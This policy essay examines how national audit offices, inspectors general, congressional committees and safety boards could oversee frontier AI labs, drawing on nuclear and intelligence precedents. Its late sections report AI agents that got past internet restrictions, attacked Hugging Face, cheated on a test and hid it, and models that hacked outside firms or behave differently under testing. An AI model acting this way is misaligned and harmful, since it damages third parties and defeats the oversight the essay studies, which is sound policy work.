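Openness was the purpose of the Swiss project from the start, so the team can fairly reply that it did not become open because its model was weak. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". In some respects the model is weaker because it is open. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that truly open developers have to do without some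 data, which affects performance.

Low capability makes it easier for a developer to be open but does not guarantee openness. Many companies with models no stronger than Apertus publish the weights but not the training data, and some publish neither. The Genesis Mission's scientific models are not obviously more dangerous than Apertus, yet the order that created the mission emphasises vetting and security.

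The mandate seems to best explain why the Swiss team publishes its data and methods, since this takes work and reduces performance, while the model's low capability best explains why the team could safely publish the weights. The team's own rules would probably prevent it from publishing the weights of a future version that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

A frontier lab with the same mandate could therefore keep its weights private and still publish a great deal, including its charter, its computing totals, and the subjects and conclusions of its safety tests. It could do this without revealing how to misuse the model, though it might have to withhold parts of its training method that would help rivals catch up. But a lab's owner sets its mandate, and the US government has an army and intelligence services waiting to use its AI, whereas the Swiss universities behind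 Apertus had neither. The government's mandate for the Genesis Mission requires the yearly report to go only to the president.

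## How national audit offices examine secret and high-technology programmes

A country's highest public auditor is called its supreme audit institution. In the US this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in Britain it is the National Audit Office (NAO). Both answer to the legislature rather than the executive, so they could provide external safety scrutiny even of a government-owned lab. The GAO, for example, could ask the Energy Department for the Genesis Mission's yearly report. Staff at both offices have a legal right to inspect most government files, including many that a FOIA requester would never see, but they cannot publish everything they read.

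### How an audit works

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* and the section after it contain GAO's main powers. GAO evaluates a government programme when the comptroller general, who heads GAO, decides to, when either house of Congress orders it, or when a committee responsible for the programme asks. In practice, most of the work comes from Congress. The head of the NAO, the comptroller and auditor general, has more freedom to choose what to examine.

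The auditors then collect records and check their accuracy. They might compare a progress report with the engineers' logs, interview staff without their managers present, or visit a site to see whether the equipment exists. They measure what they find against a standard, such as a law, a contract or the department's own plan, so a department that never made any commitments is much harder to criticise.

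Before publishing, auditors show a draft to the body they have examined. Robert Sheldon, who chaired the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, told MPs that the committee could not do its work unless auditors and officials had already agreed on the facts (Hansard, 1984). Reviewing the draft prevents officials from disputing the figures later, but it also lets them press for gentler wording. If the programme is secret, they can also identify passages they consider too sensitive to publish.

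After publication, the auditors check whether departments have followed their recommendations. They cannot order departments to do so and can only put pressure on them through public criticism. GAO typically reports that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years.

In a financial audit, auditors gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no significant misstatement, whether from fraud or error, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial audits overview*. In a performance audit, which the British call a value-for-money audit, they assess whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective.

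A lab could release a model that helped people make pathogens and still pass its financial audit, as long as it recorded its spending correctly. Financial auditors might still ask about the most serious problems, because the accounts would have to show the loss if a flaw forced the lab to withdraw its main product. But normally only a performance audit would examine whether managers had ignored a warning.

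### What GAO can demand

US agencies must give the comptroller general any information he needs about their activities, organisation and finances. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, he can send its head a written request, which gives the agency 20 days to respond. If it still does not produce the record, he can report the refusal to the president and Congress, and after another 20 days he can sue. An agency can therefore delay an audit by at least 40 days before a judge becomes involved.

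GAO has rarely gone to court. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice-President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing to bring it. Congress amended the law in 2017 to confirm that the comptroller general may sue for the records he needs.

The US Comptroller General may not sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that the record would fall under FOIA's exemptions for internal discussion or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. A draft safety evaluation might qualify for an exemption, since Exemption 5 covers drafts, but substantial impairment is harder to show. Neither official can delegate the decision, so a president who blocked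 a suit for a model's test results would have to explain it to Congress personally, at least in writing. A separate provision of the U.S. Code lets the president exempt some transactions about sensitive intelligence activities from audit.

GAO staff who receive secret records must protect them as carefully as the agency that supplied them, and face the same penalties as that agency's staff for leaking them. But the law does not authorise anyone to keep the information from Congress.

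US intelligence agencies long resisted audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The lawyer McClanahan told a House appropriations subcommittee that Congress compromised in 2010, after GAO complained about this resistance. Congress ordered the director of national intelligence to write the rules for GAO's access instead of setting them itself. The director's office issued those rules the following year. *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) directs agencies to cooperate and forbids them to refuse a request just because intelligence money pays for the programme. But agencies should generally withhold information for audits of their core work, including intelligence collection, analysis and analytical techniques, and they must always withhold information about sources, methods and covert action.

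GAO has done some useful work within these limits, including an examination of how the intelligence agencies use contractors. At a Senate hearing in June 2014, Senator Thomas Carper complained that "we do not have the full picture" of who those contractors were. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) treats the hearing as a sign that GAO had regained a role in overseeing intelligence.

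The directive could determine whether GAO can audit the reviews under Executive Order 14409, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The NSA could describe its secret threshold as an analytical technique. GAO could reply that the review of commercial models is a government-wide programme, and that agencies should generally share information about how they administer such programmes. GAO would have a stronger case for seeing the Commerce Department's test records, since the department's Center is not an intelligence agency.

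### Audits of government corporations

If the government bought an AI company, the Government Corporation Control Act might also apply. Congress passed it in 1945, after federal companies had multiplied during the Depression and the war. The U.S. Code's *Audits* section requires a government corporation's inspector general (an internal investigator) or an outside firm to audit its accounts. GAO can review that audit or replace it with its own, and the corporation must pay for GAO's work.

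The corporation must also give GAO any files or "property" that it considers necessary. An auditor might interpret "property" broadly enough to include the model itself, although the audit concerns only the financial statements. The corporation's annual report to Congress is due within 180 days of the end of its financial year. It covers finances and internal controls, but the Act does not require it to mention safety tests.

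The Act applies only to corporations that Congress has put on one of two lists in the U.S. Code. One has 16 wholly owned corporations, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the other has 10 with mixed ownership. Congress does not maintain the lists very carefully. It removed Amtrak in 1997, but the lists still include the Pennsylvania Avenue Development Corporation, which closed in 1996. A nationalised AI company would not be added to either list automatically. But an agency needs specific legal authority to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency, so Congress could set the audit terms when it granted that authority.

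GAO's access would vary with the form of ownership:

| AI project | GAO's route to the records | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Model built at an Energy Department laboratory | General right to inspect agency records | Auditors need clearances, and admission to any special access programme |
| Wholly owned company | General powers, plus the 1945 Act if Congress lists the company | The Act's audits cover accounts, not safety |
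| Half-owned lab under S. 4825 | Files of the Commission, as part of the Treasury | The lab is on neither list and keeps its private managers |
| Model run by an intelligence agency | The 2011 directive | The agency can withhold its core work |
| Private lab | Records of certain government contracts, or the lab's consent | GAO can subpoena only what a law or agreement already entitles it to see |

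Nationalisation would therefore give federal auditors much more access than they have now, unless the government placed the lab inside an intelligence agency.

### Confidential reporting in Britain and Germany

The National Audit Office audits the full accounts of Britain's three intelligence agencies, but the public sees only a combined statement. The Cabinet Office's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) puts the agencies' total spending at about £5.2 billion but does not break this down by agency or purpose. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee can see the separate accounts under rules that ministers set.

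This arrangement can leave one politician with a warning they cannot share. In the 2000s Sir John Bourn, then head of the NAO, declined to give a clean opinion on the accounts of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, because he had been "unable to obtain all the information and explanations" he needed. Accountancy Age's *Spies stayed cold* complained that only the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, had seen the report, and that other members could not read it even in confidence. If something similar happened at a state-owned AI lab, the chair might learn that auditors could not find some safety records but be unable to tell the public which ones were missing.

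Ministers can also stop the auditors from seeing papers about their own decisions. Norton-Taylor (2011) reported in *David Cameron 'prevented independent watchdog seeing aircraft carrier papers'* that the prime minister personally intervened to keep documents about two new carriers from the NAO. The auditors could still examine the contract, but they lost access to evidence about why the government had gone ahead. The equivalent papers for an AI project would be those in which ministers weighed a warning about a model against their reasons for releasing it.

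Germany relies on a small group rather than a single chair to scrutinise secret spending. Under section 10a of the federal budget code, parliament can let a confidential committee drawn from the budget committee approve spending plans that must stay secret. The federal audit office audits that spending and reports to the group, to the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services, and to the ministries concerned. A group with members from several parties is harder for a government to win over than one chair, and its members can discuss a worrying audit with each other, though not with voters.

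Auditors in other countries have broad access to secrets but little freedom to report them. According to a document from the Parliament of Australia, auditors there can enter government premises, search files and make witnesses testify under oath. Those who examine the intelligence agencies hold security clearances. But the auditor-general must leave out of public reports any information that would damage security or defence.

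### Audits of weapons and intelligence programmes

In 1972 the British government began a project called Chevaline, which used decoys to help its Polaris nuclear missiles get past the defences around Moscow. The government expected to spend £175 million. Some members of the cabinet did not know about the project, and successive governments hid it from Parliament until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, disclosed that it would cost about £1,000 million. Much of the increase was due to inflation, but Sheldon told MPs that the cost was still £530 million in 1972 prices, three times the original figure. The project was also five years late.

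According to Hansard (1980), Pym refused to give yearly figures because they would reveal the timetable. That May, another minister named the part of the defence budget that funded the project. Parliament had therefore been approving the money under a heading too broad to show what it was for. An auditor could have correctly certified those accounts every year without MPs learning that the project existed.

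A reporting threshold is only useful if officials apply it to the projects they most want to hide. After the Public Accounts Committee published a critical report, it began to receive information on every defence project costing more than £100 million. Within a few years, however, the government had kept another project from Parliament, a spy satellite called Zircon that was expected to cost about £500 million. The journalist Duncan Campbell revealed this in 1987, and the government cancelled the satellite that year because of its cost.

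The NAO had more success examining GCHQ's move to a new headquarters in Cheltenham. In 1997 managers assumed that staff could switch off each computer system, carry it to the new building and restart it, at a cost of about £41 million. The agency's board received a figure of only £20 million, and GCHQ could never explain why. While checking the computers for the millennium bug, staff realised that the systems were so interdependent that moving them this way would have stopped most intelligence production for two years. By late 1999 the estimate was £450 million. The Treasury refused to pay that much, so GCHQ spread out the move. It would spend £308 million over the first five years and another £43 million to keep part of an old site running until 2012.

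The National Audit Office's *Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)* (2003), a report that anyone could buy for £8.25, explains a serious failure in a project at one of Britain's most secretive organisations without describing what the computers did. The auditors concluded that ministers who approved the project in 1997 could not have known its real cost. GCHQ's own staff had already found the problem, and a retired general had reviewed the project's management for the cabinet secretary. The NAO checked their account independently and made it public.

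In the United States, GAO regularly publishes reports on nuclear weapons programmes. Its June 2025 review of major weapons found that the combined cost estimates for 30 programmes had risen by $49.3 billion in a year. The Sentinel intercontinental missile accounted for more than $36 billion of the increase. In September 2025 GAO reported that the Air Force might have to keep Minuteman III missiles in service until 2050 and had no plan to manage the risks of replacing them with Sentinel. The public learned about a possible weakness in the nuclear deterrent, although many technical details of both missiles remain classified.

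Financial audits of secret work can also expose basic failures, sometimes very late. The head of the NAO qualified the Ministry of Defence's 2024–25 accounts for two reasons, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Ministry of Defence Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2026). One problem, the UK Defence Journal reported in June 2026, was that the ministry lacked records to support more than £6 billion of assets. AWE, the state-owned nuclear-warhead company, had misclassified old spending as investment in infrastructure, and some of the errors dated from 2007. Given AWE's poor records of its buildings, ministers should not assume that an AI lab would document its safety tests well.

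The committee also said that the costs of nuclear programmes were too opaque for Parliament to challenge. In *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), the UK Government promised to seek a new Commons committee that could consider the NAO's reports on the subject. The government had still not set it up in September, according to *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money* (Allison, 2026).

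### What auditors could find out about a frontier model

Audit offices have published a lot about AI, mostly about how public bodies use it. In December 2023 GAO checked the AI inventories of 20 US agencies and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate. The NAO surveyed 87 British public bodies for a March 2024 report and found that 37% had deployed AI. Legislators can use these reports but will learn little from them about whether any particular model is dangerous.

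The Netherlands Court of Audit has come closer to testing actual systems. In 2022 it examined the governance, data, privacy and computer security of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Only three met all its basic requirements, and the court named the systems that failed. The police, for example, had not checked whether a system for predicting crime was biased.

Audit offices have also published methods for auditing AI. GAO's 2021 framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have written a joint guide to auditing machine learning, which explains what documents to request and how to test a model's results. Both work best for a model with a fixed job, such as detecting benefit fraud, because an auditor can compare its answers with the right ones. They are harder to apply to a frontier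 model because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

Auditors would also need specialists. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that now has more than 100 people, and GAO can also hire outside experts. But the team covers subjects from vaccines to satellites, and leading AI labs pay far more than the government. GAO's funding is also insecure. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget almost in half, although Congress eventually kept it level.

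A competent auditor could find out a lot even without running the model. Suppose officials classified all of the earlier report on water-treatment plants, including the dangerous prompt and the note about a colleague's warning. An auditor with the right clearance could still read it, ask which managers had received the warning, and compare the lab's system card with its internal test results. The audit office could then publish a finding that managers had released the model despite a written warning, while leaving out the prompt.

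Officials would still review the draft and might insist that the warning itself was classified. But the auditors report to Congress, so they could at least give the full version to cleared legislators. This is an advantage over FOIA, where a requester who receives a redacted page has nobody to ask what was removed.

An auditor would have more trouble saying whether the model was safe enough to release. The NAO is not allowed to question the merits of a government's policy objectives. It could report that a minister had broken the rules for releasing models, but would have to be careful about saying that the rules were too lax. GAO has more freedom to suggest changes in the law. Neither office has an agreed standard for how much help a model can give with a biological weapon before it is too dangerous to release. If the lab had set its own limit before testing, auditors could check whether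 it kept to that limit or raised it after seeing the results.

### Whether auditors find danger as well as waste

Accountants may not be the right people to look for dangerous AI. The Chevaline and GCHQ audits were about money, and Sheldon stressed that his committee was concerned with financial control, not defence policy. An office that mainly looks for waste might make a lab less safe by criticising it for spending months on tests that found nothing.

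GAO's record suggests this doubt is only partly justified. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. They received a genuine licence within 28 days, altered it to remove the quantity limit, and got two suppliers to agree to sell them equipment containing enough material for a small dirty bomb. Investigators could use a similar method to test whether a criminal could pose as one of the "trusted partners" that get early access to a powerful model.

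A 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined cases in which laboratories sent out samples of dangerous pathogens that they mistakenly believed they had killed. The federal programme that regulates such pathogens reported ten of these incidents between 2003 and 2015. GAO found another eleven through the ordinary audit work of examining records and questioning officials.

GAO's 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapons is perhaps the best precedent for AI. GAO reviewed Defense Department tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development. In one case, two testers broke into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, developers had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test. Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. GAO published these findings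 without naming the weapons.

An audit of a frontier lab could reveal the same kinds of failure, such as repeated warnings, unfixed problems and managers who explain away bad results. But the auditors in 2018 relied on specialists who had already attacked the weapons and recorded what happened. They probably could not have found the vulnerabilities themselves. If a state-owned lab did not test for deception, for example, auditors could report the lack of testing but could not supply the results.

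Audit offices have shown that they can criticise weak risk assessments. In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed assessments of how AI might endanger US infrastructure, including energy and water systems. It found that none had fully measured the level of risk, because none combined the likelihood of an attack or failure with the harm it would cause. That criticism calls for more safety work, which is some reassurance that auditors would not treat such work as waste.

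### Audits and the pace of new models

The slowness of audits is a more serious problem. GCHQ knew by late 1999 that its move would cost ten times as much as planned. The NAO reported on the move in July 2003, and the Public Accounts Committee criticised the increase in June 2004, according to Public Finance's *PAC slams costs of GCHQ move* (2004). GAO's larger performance audits often take a year or more. At the current pace of releases, an audit of one AI model would often be published after two or three successors had been released.

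An audit of how the lab makes decisions would stay useful for longer. If managers shortened the tests for one model because they were in a hurry, they may well do so again, so the finding would still matter after the lab had retired that model. Auditors could also examine several releases together to help them distinguish a single mistake from a routine practice.

Audit offices can work faster if legislators require it. When Congress created the $700 billion bank rescue on 3 October 2008, it told GAO to report at least every 60 days. GAO published its first report 60 days later, on 2 December, and warned that the Treasury had no good way of checking whether banks were using the money as intended. The programme had only just begun, so the Treasury could still change it. Reports every 60 days would come too late to stop most individual AI releases, but a lab that skipped a safety test on one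 model would have to explain why before it had released many more.

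## Legislative committees, inspectors general and independent safety boards

If auditors found that a state-owned AI lab was skipping safety tests, only Congress could change the law or cut off the lab's money. Oversight would therefore depend heavily on what legislators could find out for themselves and how hard they were willing to press the lab.

### Powers over a public lab and a private one

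Congress would set a government lab's budget and could attach conditions to it, such as barring the lab from spending money on releasing a model until an outside team had tested it. Congress could also write safety duties into law. The Senate could reject the president's choice of director. Committees could question the lab's managers at public hearings or, when the subject was secret, in closed briefings.

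Confirmation gives senators an unusual chance to demand documents. The Obama administration had long refused to show the Senate intelligence committee its legal opinions on killing American terrorism suspects abroad, but it let members read them in early 2013, shortly before they voted on John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA. Under S. 4825, senators could bargain in the same way over nominees to the Commission, but not over the chief executive of a lab that the government half owns.

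Congress does not approve a private lab's budget or managers, but it can hold hearings, pass laws that bind the lab, and issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Committees can also subpoena government officials, but they have more trouble enforcing those subpoenas. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private party, but it excludes officials who refuse on the executive branch's behalf. Prosecutors who answer to the president decide whether to bring criminal charges for defying Congress.

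Nationalisation would give Congress more control over an AI lab in principle, but in any dispute over documents its opponent would be the president instead of a company. Two cases illustrate the difference. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, an advertising website, about sex trafficking. The company resisted, but a judge ordered it to comply in August 2016, and in January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that the people in its advertisements were children. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021, after a new president had taken office.

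### When only a few members may know

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, though their staff do. But membership does not entitle anyone to see every secret, and the number of members who learn about a project depends on how the executive branch categorises it:

| Category | Who in Congress must be told |
|---|---|
| Intelligence programme | Both intelligence committees |
| Defense Department special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees, in a yearly report |
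| Special access programme with a reporting waiver | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees |
| Covert action, in "extraordinary circumstances" | Eight congressional leaders |

The eight are the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two Senate party leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The restriction to eight applies to covert action, meaning secret attempts to influence events abroad, so it would not cover an AI lab as such, though it might cover using the lab's model against a foreign government's computers. The waiver for special access programmes is more likely to matter. The defence secretary can grant one if the normal report would harm national security, and a similar rule covers the agency that runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories.

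Overseers who are briefed on a secret programme often cannot ask anyone to explain it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. The rules barred him from consulting his staff. In a handwritten letter to Vice-President Cheney, he said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the New York Times had exposed the programme. A senator told that an AI model behaved differently when it recognised a test would need a specialist's help at least as much.

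Members of Congress also generally cannot tell voters the secrets they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not describe the interpretation. Two years later the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But a member who reveals secrets this way risks punishment by colleagues and is unlikely to be given much more classified information.

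The Senate intelligence committee's investigation of the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects shows that a committee can investigate a secret programme thoroughly and tell the public what it found. From 2009 the committee's cleared staff worked through about six million pages of CIA records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of more than 500 pages, concluding that the CIA had misled officials about how brutal its methods were and how well they worked. However, the inquiry began only after the interrogations had ended, CIA officers searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the full report is still classified.

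### The Manhattan Project and the Joint Committee

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs at a cost of about $2 billion. Very few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. War Department officials hid the early spending under vague headings in the army's budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, began asking about an enormous plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, asked him to stop, and Truman agreed.

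By 1944 the Manhattan Project's spending was too large to hide completely, so Stimson and his colleagues told seven congressional leaders about the project, and those leaders got the money approved without explaining what it was for. The war gave officials an excellent reason for secrecy, but Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and until then Soviet spies inside the project knew far more about it than he did.

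Congress tried to prevent this from happening again. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Few committees have had a stronger right to information. The joint committee's staff held clearances for nuclear secrets, it could send bills to both chambers, and from 1954 the commission's construction projects needed its authorisation.

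The committee used these powers largely to push the programme forward. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb when most of the atomic energy commissioners opposed it. Later the committee championed nuclear submarines and power stations. Some of its leading members represented states with large nuclear sites. Clinton Anderson was a senator for New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson for Washington, home of the Hanford plutonium works.

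In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Its experts studied the question again in the mid-1960s and found that an accident at one of the newer, larger reactors could be much worse. The commission kept that study from the public until 1973. The committee had a legal right to such information but did not force the study's release.

The committee did provide some oversight. Its 1957 public hearings on radioactive fallout brought scientists who disagreed with each other before a national audience. But its members were far more likely to complain that the commission was moving too slowly than that it was taking too many risks. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

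The same thing could easily happen to an AI committee. Legislators who wanted their country to beat China would have the strongest reason to seek seats on it. If the government owned the lab, legislators whose districts housed its data centres would also have local jobs to protect. Giving these members full access to safety reports would not make them want to delay a release.

### Inspectors general

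An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Congress created most of these posts through the Inspector General Act of 1978. Inspectors general have a right to the agency's records, can subpoena documents from its contractors, and publish most of their unclassified reports. They report to Congress twice a year. If they find a particularly serious problem, they can report it to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not change it.

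The Energy Department's inspector general could therefore investigate a model built at a national laboratory, and would already have staff with the necessary clearances. The Treasury's inspector general could investigate the Commission under S. 4825. However, the heads of the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments can stop an investigation to protect national security, provided that Congress learns the reasons. A nationalised company might need its own inspector general, like those at Amtrak and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

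Secrecy delays the publication of inspectors general's findings. In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general completed a highly critical report on the agency's interrogations. It described interrogators threatening a prisoner with a gun and a power drill. The government released most of the report in August 2009, after a FOIA lawsuit. Still, the inspector general had full access and was able to find and record the abuse while the programme was running, which no FOIA requester or journalist could have done as well.

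Inspectors general also need protection from dismissal. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. Presidents of both parties have replaced inspectors general, but dismissing so many at once also removed people in the middle of investigations. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again. An inspector general who found that a president's favourite AI project was dangerous would have this precedent in mind.

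### A safety board for secret sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board comes closest to an outside body that examines dangerous secret work and publishes what it finds. Congress created it in 1988, after years of revelations about contamination and decaying equipment at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members from among nuclear safety experts, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board has about a hundred staff, who hold clearances and do not answer to the energy secretary. Some are stationed permanently at the larger sites.

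The Board's staff inspect a building, read its safety analysis and talk to the engineers. If they find a serious weakness, the Board can vote to send the energy secretary a formal recommendation. The secretary can comment on a draft before the Board publishes the final version without any classified details. The secretary must then publicly accept or reject the recommendation and produce a plan for anything accepted. The Board can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it cannot close a building or fine a contractor.

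Energy secretaries have accepted nearly all of the Board's recommendations, at least in part. In a 2009 recommendation, the Board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of radiation. In 2011 the Board reported on a waste-treatment plant under construction at Hanford, where an engineer named Walter Tamosaitis had lost his place on the project after raising safety concerns. Its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and concluded that managers discouraged people from reporting technical problems. Outsiders would want this sort of finding about an AI lab, and the Board published it without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

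Even when the department accepts a recommendation, it may not fix the problem, and work on some recommendations has continued for many years. In 2017 the Board's own chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed abolishing it, arguing that it was a relic of the Cold War. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the Board's access to staff, documents and lower-risk buildings. Congress responded the next year by giving the Board a right to "prompt and unfettered access", and the department rewrote its order.

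In 2025, departures left the Board without the three members it needs for a quorum. Staff could still inspect sites and write reports, but the Board could not vote on new recommendations. A president who wants less scrutiny can legally get this result by not nominating anyone.

The Board's remit covers the buildings where people handle nuclear material, but not the safety of the weapons themselves. A similar gap would matter more in AI, because the main hazard is the model itself. A board that could inspect only a lab's security and procedures might approve both while the lab released a model that helped people make pathogens.

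### What Congress asked private labs in 2026

Congress got a chance to use its powers over private labs after OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked for a briefing on 3 August.

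A week later Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 colleagues in sending OpenAI 23 questions. He also wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, points out that these letters are weak because members of the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Casar therefore had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to arrange public hearings with the companies' chief executives.

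OpenAI answered a week late, on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material that it and others had already published. In his reply, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released logs of its agents' actions. He listed unanswered questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests, and how the company had rated the models' dangerous abilities before the evaluation. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, says that Anthropic failed to fully answer most of the questions.

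Casar was also unhappy with the outside investigation that OpenAI had arranged with two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May. In a letter of 9 September, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything they requested. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any advice from its own Safety and Security Committee. By contrast, he could look up whether an energy secretary had rejected the nuclear Board's advice.

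Blumenthal had no subpoena power either, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the subcommittee that opened an investigation the same day, Axios reported. In his letter, Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The letter contained sixteen questions but was not a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls.

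OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, testified instead. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been cheating on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told senators that researchers had no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning humans cannot read.

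METR had published much of this in August, so the hearing added more publicity than information. But senators could question independent specialists in public, which Rockefeller could not do even in private. If a state-owned lab had suffered the same breach and officials had classified it, Painter could have testified only if the government had given METR access, and probably only in a closed session.

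### What the incoming majority proposes

The Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January 2027, so Casar, who sits on the House Oversight Committee, may get another chance to ask for the logs. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, expects subpoenas early in the year and hearings with AI leaders. The firm tells companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, because committees control their own records and can quote or publish them. It also warns that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that most disputes end in compromise.

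One of the first investigations will concern the government's influence over Nvidia. In November the chipmaker reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and its board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes members of both parties demanding to know who had said what. Robert Garcia, the incoming Oversight chairman, objected to any president taking part in the board decisions of a company they have invested in. Huang was still due to answer three House committees' questions on 1 December, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was no longer on the witness list for a Senate hearing two days later. If the government owned half of every large AI company, Congress would have to investigate this kind of influence routinely.

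The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Sanders unveiled on 23 September. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to file plans with the department before building a model and get its approval before deploying one. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

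*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill would give the department's secretary complete access to the labs' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. An inspector with that access could read the logs that OpenAI withheld from Casar and run the model. Unlike the nuclear Board, which has similar access to buildings but cannot stop anything, the department could refuse to approve a release.

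The public might learn much less. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, promises monitoring for dangerous capabilities at every stage of a model's life and an expert board to give independent advice, but mentions no duty to publish what inspectors find. The department would be subject to FOIA, though Exemption 4 would protect much of what it took from private labs. By contrast, Sanders's earlier bill on data centres would require the Energy Department to publish detailed quarterly reports on each large AI data centre and allow it to verify them through inspections and subpoenas, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

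Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act connects inspection to public ownership more directly. According to the text on congress.wiki, a federal testing programme would develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The government would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment.

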